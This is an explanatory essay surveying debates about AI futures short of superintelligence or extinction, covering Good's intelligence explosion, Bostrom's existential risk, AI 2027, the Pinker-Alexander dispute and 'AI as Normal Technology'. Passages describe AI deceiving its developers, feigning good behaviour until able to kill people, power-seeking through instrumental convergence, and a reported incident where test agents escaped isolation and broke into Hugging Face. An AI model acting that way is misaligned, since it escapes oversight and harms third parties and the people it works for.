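# AI futures between superintelligence and human extinction, and how public debate treats them

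## What lies between superintelligence and extinction

Public debate about the long-run future of artificial intelligence (AI) keeps returning to two outcomes. Either companies build machines far more capable than any person and disease and poverty disappear, or those machines kill everyone. Many other futures are possible. AI progress might stall. It might continue while hospitals, courts and offices take decades to make real use of it, or a handful of governments and firms might use fairly ordinary AI to increase their control over everyone else. Some people want a future with neither superintelligence nor extinction, and have proposals for maintaining it. Others expect such a future to last a few years at most.

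### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) only has to match capable humans across most intellectual work, though people use the term loosely. *Three AI Futures*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil means a machine that excels in every domain of human cognition. SiliconANGLE's 2025 news report *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* requires only that AGI do many tasks better than humans, which a good deal of existing software arguably does already.

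Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) lists four classes of existential catastrophe, and people survive in some of them. Humanity might go extinct, stagnate permanently, reach the height of its technological powers in a way that is flawed beyond repair, or reach that height without such flaws and then ruin its prospects. Bostrom calls one kind of stagnation "plateauing", in which progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above today's level, and never resumes.

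A scenario is a detailed story of how events could go, which people use to test plans, while a forecast attaches probabilities. In April 2023, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak set out five well-known scenarios in *Five Worlds of AI*. In "AI-Fizzle", according to LessWrong's *AI-Fizzle*, AI changes civilisation less than the industrial or computer revolution did. In "Futurama", AI is very capable but remains a tool, and people get used to it. "AI-Dystopia" has similar technology but bad social and political results. "Singularia" and "Paperclipalypse" are the AI-made heaven and hell. Aaronson and Barak declined to give any of these worlds a probability and noted that humanity could move from one to another over time.

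The forecasting site Metaculus later asked about the same five scenarios in *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024). Its 245 participants gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. Futurama and AI-Dystopia, the two worlds where AI matters a great deal and life stays recognisable, therefore received more than half of the probability. The question resolves in 2050, and a self-selected group this small provides only weak evidence about anything that far off.

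### How the two outcomes came to be paired

The pairing of superintelligence with extinction is older than the public debate. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture at IBM, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine able to design a better machine, which would design a better one still, in a loop now known as recursive self-improvement. People would hand over all the problems of science to the machines and no longer need to work. Good thought the result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled things.

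Good returned to the idea a few years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he also saw danger in failing to build one. In a passage that Gizmodo has since quoted, he describes an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argues, the machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

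If the argument is right, few futures lie between superintelligence and extinction. Once a machine is capable enough to start the loop of self-improvement, AI soon surpasses human level, and the outcome depends on whether the machines act in humanity's interest. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the fullest treatment of this view, argues that building superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe by default, but that careful work beforehand might lead to a very good result.

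Bostrom's earlier paper adds a reason to care about the extremes even if they are improbable. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, which allows about 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. From this Bostrom derived a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. The rule divides all possible futures into two groups. It also rests on the assumption that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person exists yet, and a reader who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the arithmetic.

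These were specialist discussions until 2023. On 30 May of that year the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Much of its influence came from its signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out. In the same release the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, also spoke of immediate risks such as misinformation and malicious use, but the statement itself mentions no AI risk other than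 extinction and proposes no remedy.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published the second text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. More than 700 people had signed at launch, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), and the institute has since listed 134,015 signatures.

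Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the other signatories were different. The institute's website dates its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), to the following March. The release lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and five Nobel laureates. It names no head of a leading AI company, and in it the institute's director attacks those companies for racing.

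The 2025 text is less binary than its reputation suggests. The context paragraph above its demand lists economic obsolescence, disempowerment and lost civil liberties before extinction, and it contrasts superintelligence with "innovative AI tools" that could bring health and prosperity. The signatories therefore have a third option in mind, though its upper limit is less clear. The paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", while Hardin's wording is "most cognitive tasks", so a system could meet Hardin's threshold without meeting the text's. SiliconANGLE reported the text as a call to suspend AGI, which would stop much more.

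Some writers object that superintelligence and extinction have pushed everything else out of view. Their complaint is about framing, which means making some aspects of an issue prominent so that certain causes and remedies come to mind first. In *Framing*, the usual reference, Entman (1993) writes that frames can define a problem, identify its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a text may not do all four. He illustrated the effect with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600. The cautious response was chosen by 72% of people when it was described as saving 200 for certain, but by 22% when the same response was described as leaving 400 to die.

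Entman's example from politics is closer to the AI case. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American news covered a real dispute over whether to go to war at once or impose sanctions first, with war probably to follow. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was hardly discussable, which shows that a fierce debate can still leave out most of the options. But Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced its readers, so the wording of the two statements isn't enough to establish how they affected public opinion.

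*(M)ending the World*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, makes an early version of the complaint. It argues that if utopia and apocalypse are both very unlikely, almost all futures must be neither. The conclusion follows from the premise, but anyone convinced by Good's argument would reject the premise, so the essay assumes what is in dispute. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues more modestly that optimists and pessimists share a sense of inevitability, which people who study the future professionally would start by questioning.

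### Three questions about the middle

An intermediate future is one in which humanity survives a stated period and nobody builds superintelligence during it. The category includes both dictatorships and golden ages, so it is of little use until it is divided further. Most of the useful distinctions come from three questions.

Benchmarks and company announcements address the question of how capable AI will become by a given date. The date is essential because a claim such as "AI will not reach X" means little without one.

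One question is how fast AI spreads into use. This process is called diffusion, and it includes the changes in work and institutions that a technology needs before it makes much difference. For example, a highly capable system that no hospital may legally use has not diffused into hospitals.

Who controls it? The answer could be the people using it, the firms that sell it, a government, or in practice nobody.

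The answers can vary separately. For example, Communications of the ACM carries a warning about "human subjugation by uncaring machines" that doesn't require AGI. Organisations automate one process after another, staff lose the power to make exceptions, and people who don't fit the rules can't get the service. In this scenario, capability is modest, diffusion is nearly total, and people have gradually lost control.

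"Intermediate" describes a period of time, however good or bad it is and whatever follows it. A world without superintelligence in 2040 might develop it in 2041. People disagree greatly about how long the period will last. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, has it ending within a few years, while the essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and measures the period in decades. By Bostrom's definition, a plateau that lasts forever is itself an existential catastrophe, and one route to it that he mentions is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. By that standard, a campaigner who wants superintelligence delayed for twenty years is asking for something very different from one who wants it never built, even if they sign the same petition.

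The table compares six candidates on the three questions. Tool AI means powerful AI kept controllable by limiting its autonomy, its generality or both. Gradual disempowerment means the loss of human influence as AI replaces people step by step in the economy, culture and government, with no sudden takeover.

| Future | How capable? | How fast does it spread? | Who controls it? |
|---|---|---|---|
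| Stall | Levels off well short of superintelligence | At any pace; existing systems can go on spreading | Much the same firms and states as today |
| Slow diffusion | May keep rising | Over decades, at the pace of institutions | Firms, professions and regulators |
| Tool AI | High, with deliberate limits on autonomy, generality or both | Possibly fast | The people who operate the tools |
| Negotiated delay | Stays under an agreed ceiling until a date or condition | Fast or slow beneath the ceiling | Governments that make and police the agreement |
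| Gradual disempowerment | Good enough to replace people in most roles | Fast and into nearly everything | Less and less any human being |
| Concentration of power | Enough for surveillance and for replacing staff who might refuse orders | Unevenly, as the rulers choose | A small group, a company or a state |

The rows overlap. A treaty that delays superintelligence could leave everyone building Tool AI in the meantime, and slow diffusion could turn into gradual disempowerment if it went on long enough.

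### One diagnosis in three futures

In a hypothetical example, a 61-year-old woman who has been coughing for two months goes for a chest scan. Each future has the same software, which finds early lung tumours more reliably than most radiologists.

Under slow diffusion, the software is on the market but her hospital doesn't have it. The insurer won't pay for it, nobody has settled who is liable when it misses a tumour, and the hospital's scan archive is too old to connect to it. She waits a week for a radiologist. If she pays privately for the software to read her scan, her doctor has no rule for weighing the result against his colleague's opinion. His working day looks much as it did ten years earlier. Some patients die of tumours the software would have caught, and very few of them ever learn that it would have caught them.

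Under Tool AI, the hospital runs every scan through software that only reads scans. The software can't order a biopsy or press a patient to have one. When it marks a shadow on a patient's left lung, she and her doctor decide what to do. He can explain the decision, and she can complain about him if it was a bad one. He has had to learn when to distrust the software, which is a new skill and probably a hard one to keep up. A less visible drawback for the patient is that nobody has built a more general and independent system, which might have connected her cough to her family history and designed a drug for her.

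Under gradual disempowerment, the patient gets the quickest answer about her scan. Software reads the scan and books the biopsy, a second system at the insurer approves or refuses it, and a third adjusts how suspicious a shadow must look to justify a biopsy, so that spending meets a cost target. Her doctor still signs the form, but after fifteen years of signing he could not read the scan unaided, and medical schools have stopped teaching the skill. If the insurer's system refuses the biopsy, she has nobody to call. Communications of the ACM describes customer service now in much the same way, with robots that handle a few standard transactions and offer no way to request an exception. Each step towards this arrangement saved time or money, and many patients did better. Because ministries and courts have also handed their decisions to software, electing a different health minister changes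 very little. She may well live longer than she would have under slow diffusion, but neither she nor her doctor has any say left in how the system treats her.

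## The view that AI leads to superintelligence, for good or ill

All three versions of the chest scan depend on the world having years to settle into some arrangement. Many people who build AI, and many who want them to stop, doubt that it has that long. They expect superintelligence to arrive soon, or to be delayed only as long as somebody actively prevents it.

### The argument in four steps

1. AI capability keeps rising. Companies have improved each generation of systems largely by training bigger ones on more data, and nobody has shown that this stops working below human level.
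2. AI takes over AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of the people who design them, the loop of self-improvement that Good imagined begins, and progress speeds up.
3. Competition prevents stopping. A company or country that pauses expects its rivals to carry on, so nobody pauses for long.
4. Control of the resulting systems either holds or fails. If it holds, people get the benefits of superintelligence. If it fails, the systems pursue goals of their own and humanity probably does not survive.

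The claim that competition will keep developers from holding back is the step that rules out a lasting middle future. Rising capability and automated research show at most that people could soon build superintelligence, which could still go unbuilt for a century if everyone able to build it held back. Automated research mainly affects the timing, since the same competitors might need decades without it. Whether people keep control determines how good the outcome is, not how soon it comes.

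Some current and former employees of AI companies support these claims. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a 2026 post that superintelligence "is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". But Wang also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, which would make little sense if competition had already decided the outcome.

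### If control holds

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote the fullest hopeful account by anyone building AI, the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He thinks such systems could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. People could then prevent or treat nearly all infectious disease, eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. He hopes for comparable gains against mental illness and poverty. He is less confident about peace and democracy, because he sees no strong reason why AI would automatically advance them.

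Amodei accepts that there are limits to how much intelligence can speed up progress. Cells grow at their own speed, clinical trials take time, some necessary data doesn't exist, and laws and habits slow change. He still expects a decade of rapid progress, partly because clever systems would find ways around some of these obstacles. Critics of superintelligence often raise the same limits as if its supporters hadn't considered them.

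Sam Altman of OpenAI is more relaxed about the transition. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the takeoff had already begun and described using AI to speed up AI research as a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. He expects the 2030s to bring abundant intelligence and energy, while people go on loving their families and swimming in lakes. He thinks each change will seem astonishing and then ordinary, so nobody will experience a sudden break. He proposes first solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available so that no one person, company or country has too much of it.

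Neither essay gives much reason to think that people will keep control of AI. Amodei deliberately sets the risks aside to describe what people would gain by avoiding them, and Altman names alignment as a task without explaining how anyone will complete it. The essays make a case for wanting the good outcome but don't establish how likely it is.

### If control fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the opposite case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They mean the title literally, writing, "We do not mean that as hyperbole" (quoted in Chilson, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*).

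Yudkowsky and Soares start their argument from how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals line by line, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people then invented sweeteners with no energy in them. A superintelligent system might likewise end up pursuing a goal that nobody intended and that only loosely resembles what its makers trained it to do, and it would be much better than people at achieving that goal.

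The argument that superintelligence could kill people rests partly on an idea called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, keeps its goal unchanged, acquires resources and becomes more capable, so systems with very different goals should all tend to seek these things. Clark points out in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that this requires only competence aimed at a goal, not consciousness or a desire to dominate. On this view, people would die because they are in the way or because the system has another use for what they live on. In an interview quoted in Newport's *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares this to builders who have nothing against ants but put a skyscraper where an ant heap used to be.

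Critics attack the word "goal". Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that whether a machine really wants anything matters for prediction. Stockfish gives both sides some support. It beats every human player whatever word people use for what it does, so a machine can be dangerous as an opponent without wanting anything in the human sense. But it has never tried to acquire a second computer or stop anyone from closing the program. Its skill at pursuing a goal inside one game didn't produce the wider behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. The argument therefore depends on systems that plan across the whole world towards open-ended goals, and the crux is whether training will produce them.

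Chilson objects that an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence and that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments instead. The objection is reasonable, but nobody would survive a direct test that confirmed the claim, so the only evidence available is from weaker systems. Chilson also misreads them as believing that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence. Their book's title begins with "if", and the book calls for governments to ban the work worldwide. Yudkowsky and Soares think the middle is unstable by default but that states could preserve it by law, so they reject the competition step in its strict form.

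AI could also cause extinction without being hostile. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could kill almost everyone into five categories, according to who intends the killing: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual, or the AI itself. In its example for states, governments hand border defence to huge fleets of drones and write their red lines into the software. A small violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses the other side's red line, and leaders who want to stop the exchange would look weak if they did. The drones do what their governments set them to do, so solving alignment in Altman's sense would not be enough to prevent this outcome.

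### AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the non-profit AI Futures Project published in April 2025, presents the four steps as a month-by-month story. A fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, chiefly to speed up its own research. Each generation helps build the next. China steals one of the models and stays only a few months behind, so officials in Washington believe any pause would help China. Late in 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them. A small committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

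In the "race" ending, the committee carries on, and the next system behaves well for years because it is waiting. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the scenario's description of the good times that follow: cures for most diseases, an end to poverty and a Dow Jones index of one million. In mid-2030 the AI decides that people are an impediment and kills them with biological weapons.

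In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside experts and builds replacements whose reasoning people can read. These systems also become superintelligent, but they obey. The United States and China reach a settlement, people become very rich, and nobody goes extinct. But the obedient superintelligence answers to the committee, and *AI 2027*'s authors have since summed up the two endings as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. By Bostrom's definition, the second could still be an existential catastrophe if the people in charge used their position badly enough and nobody could ever remove them, though unlike extinction it would leave survivors. Describing *AI 2027* as a choice between utopia and death therefore misrepresents its authors' view of the better ending.

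Both endings contain superintelligence, so neither is an intermediate future. The slowdown lasts months, while a later proposal, *AI 2040*, is meant to make the delay much longer.

The date in the title of "AI 2027" has caused some confusion. Pinker, writing in November 2026, observed that 2027 was about six weeks away and that the paper had called it the "modal" year. The mode is the single most likely year for an event. The median, which the paper placed somewhat later, is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. It is therefore consistent to pick 2027 as the best single guess and still expect a longer wait. In the scenario, AI research escapes human supervision in 2027, but the killing does not come until 2030. An uneventful New Year's Day would therefore refute very little, though an uneventful 2028 and 2029 would count heavily against the pace of events the paper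 predicted.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, argued publicly about this view in the autumn of 2026. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate on 20 September. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that debates are a spectator sport, and set out his arguments in writing instead. He called most doom scenarios "preposterous". Alexander replied with his own open letter, and Pinker published a much longer rejoinder in November.

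Pinker first argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity. They draw a line from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and extend it to omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observing it and running experiments.

Alexander replies that he needs only the common-sense claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human level. He then defends treating intelligence as a single quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, and researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. For AI systems, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor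 explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. He also recalls a 2017 joke paper that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans, even though cruise ships already are, by arguing that size has many dimensions and that a snake is long but not tall.

Alexander's record here is better than Pinker's. In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the technology, noted that GPT-3 could not reliably count the trophies on a table after somebody added one. Alexander predicted that larger models would be able to, while Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 did it easily. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* that Pinker has since admitted he underestimated how capable language models would become.

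Still, the correlations between an AI system's test scores answer only half of the objection, because even a system with a perfect score on every benchmark would have to run experiments and wait for the cells to grow. Amodei concedes this in his essay. The two sides disagree about how much these delays matter, which depends more on laboratories and factories than on the nature of intelligence.

An essay in Persuasion, replying to a call for a treaty against superintelligence, makes two objections. The first is that intelligence, like beauty, is a matter of judgement that nobody can measure, and that passing the bar exam doesn't make a machine a competent lawyer. The point about lawyers is sound, but a system could transform AI research or biology without anyone agreeing on how to measure its intelligence. The second is that self-improvement must level off, since almost every process does.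 Alexander accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no compelling argument for putting the ceiling just below human ability. That's fair, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far above human ability either. If the ceiling were only a little above the best humans, AI might transform the economy without becoming the overwhelming force that either branch of the argument requires.

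In a 2023 statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker objected more broadly to this kind of reasoning, accusing its proponents of building long chains of abstract argument on one dubious assumption after another. The arithmetic partly supports him. If someone is 80% confident in each of the first three steps and treats them as independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The middle ground between superintelligence and extinction would then last in nearly half of cases. But the steps aren't independent, because automated research would itself raise capability, and a 51% chance of superintelligence arriving soon would be reason enough to worry.

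Estimates of the risk vary widely. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. According to Prospect, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put it above 10% within a decade, which Geoffrey Hinton called "not unreasonable". Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* gives the median answer as 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). He is right that they don't come from a method anyone could check, but neither does the confidence that the risk is close to zero.

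### Whether intelligence confers power

Pinker has argued for years that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have no interest in ruling anyone. In 2022, in an exchange discussed in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", and in 2026 he again said that doom scenarios confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate. Readers of the earlier exchange replied that he had missed instrumental convergence, the theory that a machine would seek power because power is useful for whatever else it is doing, even if it has no desire to dominate. This answers the objection as Pinker worded it, but it doesn't establish that real systems will have goals that make power useful, a question the Stockfish example also left open.

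Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, makes the more practical point that an AI with the goal of taking over would still have to achieve it. In an article summarised by The Free Press Journal, he discusses the paperclip maximiser, Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns all matter into paperclips because nobody gave it any other aim. Walsh thinks the story wrongly equates intelligence with power. Ordinary life offers plenty of support for this, since the cleverest people are rarely in charge. In his view, the machine would run into planning permission, lawsuits and public anger long before it had remade the planet.

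The usual reply is that a machine could acquire power without getting past the planning system. It could earn money, persuade people, break into computers or simply wait for people to hand over control. *AI 2027* relies on the last of these. Its AI gets factories because it is useful and appears safe, so by the time it turns on people, they have already given it the means to do so. Critch and Tsimerman's drone fleets have weapons for a similar reason. Walsh's obstacles depend on people who notice a threat and still have the authority to refuse, and both stories describe how people might miss the threat or lose that authority. Because they are stories, they show that the route is conceivable, but not how many governments and companies would have to be careless at once.

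Walsh also doubts that a pandemic could wipe out humanity. Viruses that spread easily tend to be less lethal, since a virus that kills quickly has less time to infect others, and Covid-19 killed under 1% of humanity. *AI 2027* avoids this trade-off by imagining weapons that infect almost everyone silently and become lethal only when the AI sprays a chemical trigger, but it offers no evidence that any human or machine could make them. Walsh finds one scenario harder to dismiss, in which a superintelligence kills people by some method they cannot foresee, much as a dog cannot foresee nuclear war. This scenario is hard to argue against because it contains no details to check, but that also leaves little reason to believe it. He thinks the most probable danger is a slow decline in which people do most of the damage themselves.

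### What the Hugging Face incident adds

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents found ways to communicate, coordinated their work, and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and some of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, according to Singal in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. The agents were apparently trying to do well on the test, and Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, describes them as searching for solutions and hints.

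This is evidence about the control step, because one of the best-resourced AI companies failed to contain systems well short of superintelligence and failed to notice. The incident also looks like a small case of instrumental convergence, since the agents broke into another company as a means to a mundane end that had nothing to do with hacking it. It slightly weakens Walsh's reply, because the agents got their access without asking anyone's permission.

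The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or would have resisted being switched off. Nor does it show whether AI can take over AI research, or whether control would fail against a far more capable system. Hugging Face detected the agents. A badly sealed test environment explains a good deal of what happened, and engineers know how to seal one better, which fits Pinker's view that the remedy is careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He counts poorly constrained AI agents among the dangers he takes seriously, alongside bioterrorism and cyberattacks. Jerry Kaplan, a Stanford lecturer, went further in an interview with Mounk and compared the chance of extinction by AI to the chance that aliens land tomorrow. That comparison was easier to make before July, when AI agents broke into a company.

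The incident's effect on the competition step may matter more. Amodei cited it and the prospect of self-improving AI when he called in September for the industry to slow down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed, according to Noahpinion, and Singal reports that OpenAI then decided against releasing its latest model. If nobody could slow the race, rivals shouldn't behave like this. But agreeing with a blog post doesn't commit a company to anything, a company can keep using a model it withholds from the public, and President Trump was resisting calls for a slowdown. Amodei wants to build AI "at a balanced rate", with time for safety work to catch up. Even if his plan succeeded completely, it would only lengthen the middle period before superintelligence arrived.

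## The view that AI will spread slowly, like electricity

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect a long middle period even if no AI company ever slows down. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity, which changed society enormously but took decades to do it. They accept the first step of the argument for superintelligence, that AI capability will keep rising, perhaps indefinitely. They disagree with the argument about how quickly capability changes the world and who holds the power when it does.

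### Description, prediction and prescription

Narayanan and Kapoor mean three things when they call AI normal technology. First, they describe today's AI as a tool people control, and say that thinking of it as a humanlike mind doesn't help explain its effects on society. Second, they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, with people and organisations in charge throughout. They call this the median outcome and decline to put probabilities on it. Third, they recommend that people keep treating AI as a tool, which they think requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough.

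Someone could accept the description of today's chatbots as mere tools but reject the prediction that AI will spread slowly, because later systems might be different. The prediction also depends on whether people follow the prescription. If AI spreads slowly through medicine because regulators and hospital managers insist on testing it, it may spread much faster once they stop. In their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". This makes the view hard to test, since a supporter could blame any failed prediction on people who ignored the advice.

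Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers a long intermediate period in which AI is far more advanced than today's, and they say they don't know what comes after it. They point out that someone living at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

### From discovery to economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor adapt their mechanism from older research on how innovations spread. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and institutions eventually reorganise around the new way of working. Each stage has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't make courts or hospitals change faster. Narayanan illustrated the stages with the software examples in this table, which come from *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides for a World Bank conference.

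| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Limited computing power, and researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Unreliable performance, and knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Laws and organisations that no single user can change |

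Even invention may be slower than it looks. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but Johan Chu and James Evans studied more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in crowded fields. Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on this point, because they think their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. The stages after invention would still take time.

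"AI as Normal Technology" uses the self-driving car as its safety-critical example. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and losing a game harmed no one. Self-driving software improves through a similar loop, in which better software can drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data for the next improvement. But a mistake on the road can kill someone, so companies could expand each round only a little beyond the last, and the process took more than twenty years.

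Narayanan and Kapoor think a major obstacle to useful AI agents is what they call the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. In a paper described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their coauthors suggest that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. An agent that booked the right flight nine times in ten would have a respectable accuracy score, but a travel company couldn't leave it unsupervised.

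Benchmarks make it easy to miss the gap between AI's test results and its usefulness in professional work. They need questions with clear answers, which are rare in the most valuable work. In law, it is easy to check whether a program has sorted requests into the right area of law. It is much harder to measure how well a program prepares a legal filing, because that involves judgement and good lawyers disagree about strategy. Yet automating filings would change the profession far more than automating the sorting.

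A company can offer a finished product to hundreds of millions of people overnight. Narayanan and Kapoor call this deployment and distinguish it from diffusion, which depends on how much people use the product and for what. They admit in the guide that AI's arrival feels faster than the internet's did, and that they were wrong to dismiss the feeling as a cognitive bias. Home internet access was expensive at first, so people had years to get used to the idea before deciding whether to get it. New AI features arrive all at once, so everyone has to decide immediately whether to use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people usually decide not to.

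The main historical example for the last stage is the electrification of factories, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the economic historian Paul David. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who switched to electricity found that it improved efficiency little. Larger gains required them to redesign the whole factory layout around the production line, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained them. Industries had to learn how to do this by experiment.

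Other institutions can take longer to adopt new technology. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the problems the delay causes. No airline or controller can modernise the system alone.

The essay also cites computers and the internet as technologies that took decades to have their full effect. It is sensible to expect AI to follow the same pattern unless someone can name the obstacle it removes, though a few cases can't establish a law of history.

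### Capability and power

Steven Pinker objects that intelligence isn't a single quantity, and Narayanan and Kapoor similarly doubt that species can be placed on one scale of intelligence. They think power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and tools give them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think an AI system should be compared with a group of people using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system would be more intelligent than that group.

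People who fear superintelligence worry that AI will become more capable, gain power as a result, and escape human control. They usually assume that nobody can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, hoping that a powerful system will at least have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent a catastrophe by stopping capable systems from gaining that much power.

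Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that could count against their view if proven wrong. They expect that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people using simple tools, either at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't think an AI's success at getting charitable donations shows that it could persuade someone to do something dangerous, because people often give to charity voluntarily.

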